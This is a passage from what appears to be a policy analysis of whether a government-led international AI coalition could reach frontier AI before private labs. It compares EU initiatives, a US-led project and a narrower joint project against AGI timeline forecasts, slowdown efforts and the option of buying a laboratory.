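The note also raises the concern that a worldwide democracy would make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. This gives some support to a democratic coalition, although 31% is still a lot. Opinions about national government are also weak evidence of how a country's delegates would vote on AI.

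A UN-led project would represent far more people, and including China could remove the most dangerous race. MacAskill thinks such a project is less feasible than his plan for a coalition, partly because the United States would have to give up so much power. He also fears stalemate in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto decisions. His plan's temporary rules, shared benefits and security promises would make exclusion less harmful, but the coalition would still decide what outsiders received.

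### A narrower joint project

According to Forethought's 2024 note, the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the choice between one project and several. The note outlines a project that would carry out only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests. The project would have to share models close to the frontier with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers.

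*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private partnership for the United States and its allies that would get the most advanced chips first and carry out most frontier training. Private developers could join it, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. According to the paper, the partnership would probably offer better security and greater legitimacy than private companies, but it would be more bureaucratic and might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

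Dividing the work this way would preserve some competition and give outsiders better access to AI. It would not restore rivals able to train frontier models, so the members would still need to inspect training closely. The alternative in the 2024 note would keep several developers but require each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. Allied governments could sit on that body without running a laboratory, and an independent developer could still expose a failure the others had missed.

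The founders of a joint project can decide how many people see the model weights, who may stop a test and whether allies can block a release. Whatever they decide, spies could target more governments, and the project would have to reconcile several national interests. Any project short of worldwide membership would also leave some people without a vote. The founders also can't guarantee a lead long enough for a pause, because that depends partly on how quickly their rivals advance.

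## Is there time for a coalition to get there first?

A coalition probably does not have enough time if the fastest forecasts of late 2026 are right. Some forecasters think AI could do all office work before the end of 2027, when the EU's largest computing centres will at best be under construction. If AGI instead arrives around 2050, as some surveys estimate, a coalition would have time for almost any plan.

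### When each route could have a working system

The European Future AI Initiative is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, but each country must first complete its own procedures for joining, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory has no managers or research programme yet, so any date for a working system would be a guess.

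The EU's AI gigafactories keep getting delayed. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the November deadline for bids was moved to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a later extension to 30 December for the larger sites. Virkkunen told reporters that member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, and that she hoped the projects could start within a year. If a contract were signed in November 2027, the 18 months allowed for construction would have the site open by May 2029.

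A site may also open well below its full size. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that firm EU funding covers only the first phase, and that a second phase would raise capacity 2.5 to 3 times. If 100,000 chips is the final size, a site would open with 33,000–40,000. The rules reserve half of that capacity, or 17,000–20,000 chips, for training. At the speed assumed earlier for Blackwell chips, those chips would need about a year to repeat Grok 4's training.

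If governments launched Leicht's project in January 2027 and it took the two years he estimates, it would reach the frontier around January 2029. This timeline doesn't include the time they would need to negotiate the project.

A US-led project could begin with an American company's frontier model, so most of the delay would come from negotiating the agreement. Intelsat's founders took two years to reach an agreement after the US passed the Communications Satellite Act, and even in wartime almost two years passed between Roosevelt's offer to Britain and the Quebec Agreement. At that pace, talks that began in January 2027 would end around January 2029. NATO has no plan to build such a system, so no date can be estimated for a NATO project.

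### When someone else might get there

The fastest forecasts draw heavily on a study of one company. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and saw no major bottleneck ahead.

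Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its timelines earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed, and even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

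The table compares the group's forecasts with three other sources. OpenAI's date is a target, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it. The Metaculus dates come from a July 2026 list and combine the predictions of the website's users. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The automated coder's date comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

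| Milestone | What it means | Forecast or target | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project) | No |
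| OpenAI's automated researcher | AI can advance research on deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 (AI Futures Project) | Yes |
| "Weakly general" AI | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 (Metaculus median) | No |
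| "General" AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 (Metaculus median) | Roughly |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (expert median, if it arrives before 2100) | Yes, with a high bar |

An automated coder could replace a company's programmers and still fall short of AGI because it was bad at choosing experiments, treating patients or running a ministry. It matters here because it would speed up the company's remaining work on AGI. The mid-2028 forecast is outdated, since the same forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

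The evidence behind the November forecasts is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than real research. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate in several ways and mostly arrive at dates in 2027 or 2028, but several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so the agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks.

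Other observers have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He advises against any plan that works only if AGI comes soon or only if it comes late. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says many premises behind these warnings remain hotly contested. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures predate METR's study and may have changed since.

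The size of the speed-up matters a great deal to a coalition. Suppose AGI were four years away at the old pace of progress. At 1.4 times that pace, AGI would arrive in 2.9 years, and Leicht's project, if launched today, would have about ten months at the frontier before then. At 1.9 times, AGI would arrive in 2.1 years, leaving the project about five weeks at the frontier.

### Which routes could be first

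A coalition that spent two years reproducing today's best model would still be far behind the leader. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, the leader would in that time have made progress that previously took almost four years.

Renting the leader's coding agents, as Leicht proposes, might not be enough to keep up. The Indian Express reports that the speed-up at Anthropic came from models the company had not released. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These were informal polls, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But if the internal models are even somewhat better, a coalition renting the public ones would start at a disadvantage, and contracts with Anthropic's competitors might not remove it.

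In the next table, a route "could be first" if it would have a frontier model before AGI arrived, "late" if it would have a working model that was still behind the leader's, and "irrelevant" if it would have no model that mattered by then. The table assumes governments launch Leicht's project, or begin talks on a US-led one, in January 2027. The 2029 column assumes AGI arrives about a year after OpenAI's automated researcher.

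| Route | AGI by the end of 2027 | AGI in early 2029 | AGI in late 2032 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Late, unless it finds a better method | Could be first, with far more money |
| A model trained in a gigafactory | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Late | Could be first, after several generations of new machines |
| Leicht's coalition | Irrelevant | Late, or level at best | Could be first | Could be first, if members keep paying |
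| US-led project with an American laboratory | Irrelevant | Could be first, if talks finish in time | Could be first | Could be first |

"Could be first" means only that a coalition would have enough time. A project that reached the frontier in 2029 would still have to outdo several American companies until 2032.

The forecasts above are about when a system will arrive, not who will build it, so they don't give a probability that a coalition will be first. Leicht calls his own project unlikely to happen but doesn't estimate the probability.

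### What could change the answer

#### A plateau in progress

It would help a coalition if the leading models stopped improving for several years before anyone reached AGI, because latecomers could then catch up. Investors might also lose patience with AI companies, which would make chips and researchers cheaper, while governments could keep funding AI for security reasons. A laboratory looking for new methods, such as the European Future AI Initiative, would become more valuable.

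METR's findings are evidence against a plateau, since even its estimate of 1.4 times the earlier pace is an acceleration. A plateau could still come, because tests with clear answers may hide slow progress on messier work, but a coalition would have little reason to count on one. Governments might also lose interest if progress slowed, because many of them would support an expensive project out of fear of being left behind, and a plateau would make that fear look exaggerated.

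#### An agreed slowdown

For Leicht's project to reach the frontier first, the leading companies would all have to slow down. If AGI were otherwise due at the end of 2027, the delay would have to be more than a year. Any agreement to slow down would also have to let the coalition continue. A limit on the capability of new models would allow this for a while, since a coalition that was behind could train models up to the limit, but then the coalition would have to stop too.

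Support for slowing AI development has grown over the past year. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI joined OpenAI in backing Dario Amodei's September call for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has also called for a pause.

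So far this support has produced little delay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was measuring an acceleration inside his own company. OpenAI paused some training in the summer but had a new model near the top of the rankings by mid-November. Both companies may have moved more cautiously than they would have otherwise, though outsiders can't measure this. But neither has given a coalition close to the year it would need.

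#### A shock that makes governments act

An attack, an accident or a lasting cut-off could persuade governments to spend money they now refuse to spend. Leicht suggests that another episode or two like the one in June might bring in countries that would stay out today. He also recalls that Germany, which is usually slow to build, completed terminals to import liquefied gas within ten months of the 2022 gas crisis.

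The gas terminals are encouraging evidence about speed, but the comparison is only partial. Germany could use existing ships to turn the liquid back into gas, and no supplier had a reason to stop Germany. The nearest equivalent for AI would be renting existing data centres, most of which belong to American companies.

Europe's response to the events of 2026 has been much smaller. At the Paris summit in December, von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions on technology as a reason to invest where dependence was most dangerous. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 80 companies presented about 30 projects there, together worth over €3 billion. That is less than 1% of what Leicht's coalition would cost. In Washington, the summer's hacking incidents led to the voluntary accord with six companies.

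A larger shock could produce a larger response, but the response might come too late. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as seeing a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or topple the government within six months, a view the magazine describes as an outlier. If such a disaster happened in mid-2027, a new project would reach the frontier in mid-2029 at the earliest. Frightened governments might also prefer to stop AI development altogether, or the United States might take over its companies and exclude its allies.

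#### Buying or taking over a laboratory

A coalition that controlled a laboratory already at the frontier would not need to catch up. To buy control of one, it would need a willing seller, enough money and Washington's consent. Half of OpenAI would cost more than Leicht's whole project, so a weaker company might be a more realistic target. Leicht noted in June that xAI was renting computers to Anthropic, which paid $1.25 billion a month for one cluster, and he took this as a sign that second-best developers make little money. The buyer of a weaker company would still have to catch up, though less than a new laboratory would.

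Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat. If it does, foreign governments could buy a stake without negotiating with its present owners, though ordinary shares would probably give them little control. The EU's planned equity fund might buy into Mistral, but Mistral is behind the frontier.

A takeover is much easier to imagine as part of a US-led project than as a way for other states to proceed without the United States, because Washington could block the purchase. It is also the only one of the four openings that could let a coalition build AGI first if AGI is less than two years away, provided the governments completed the deal in months.
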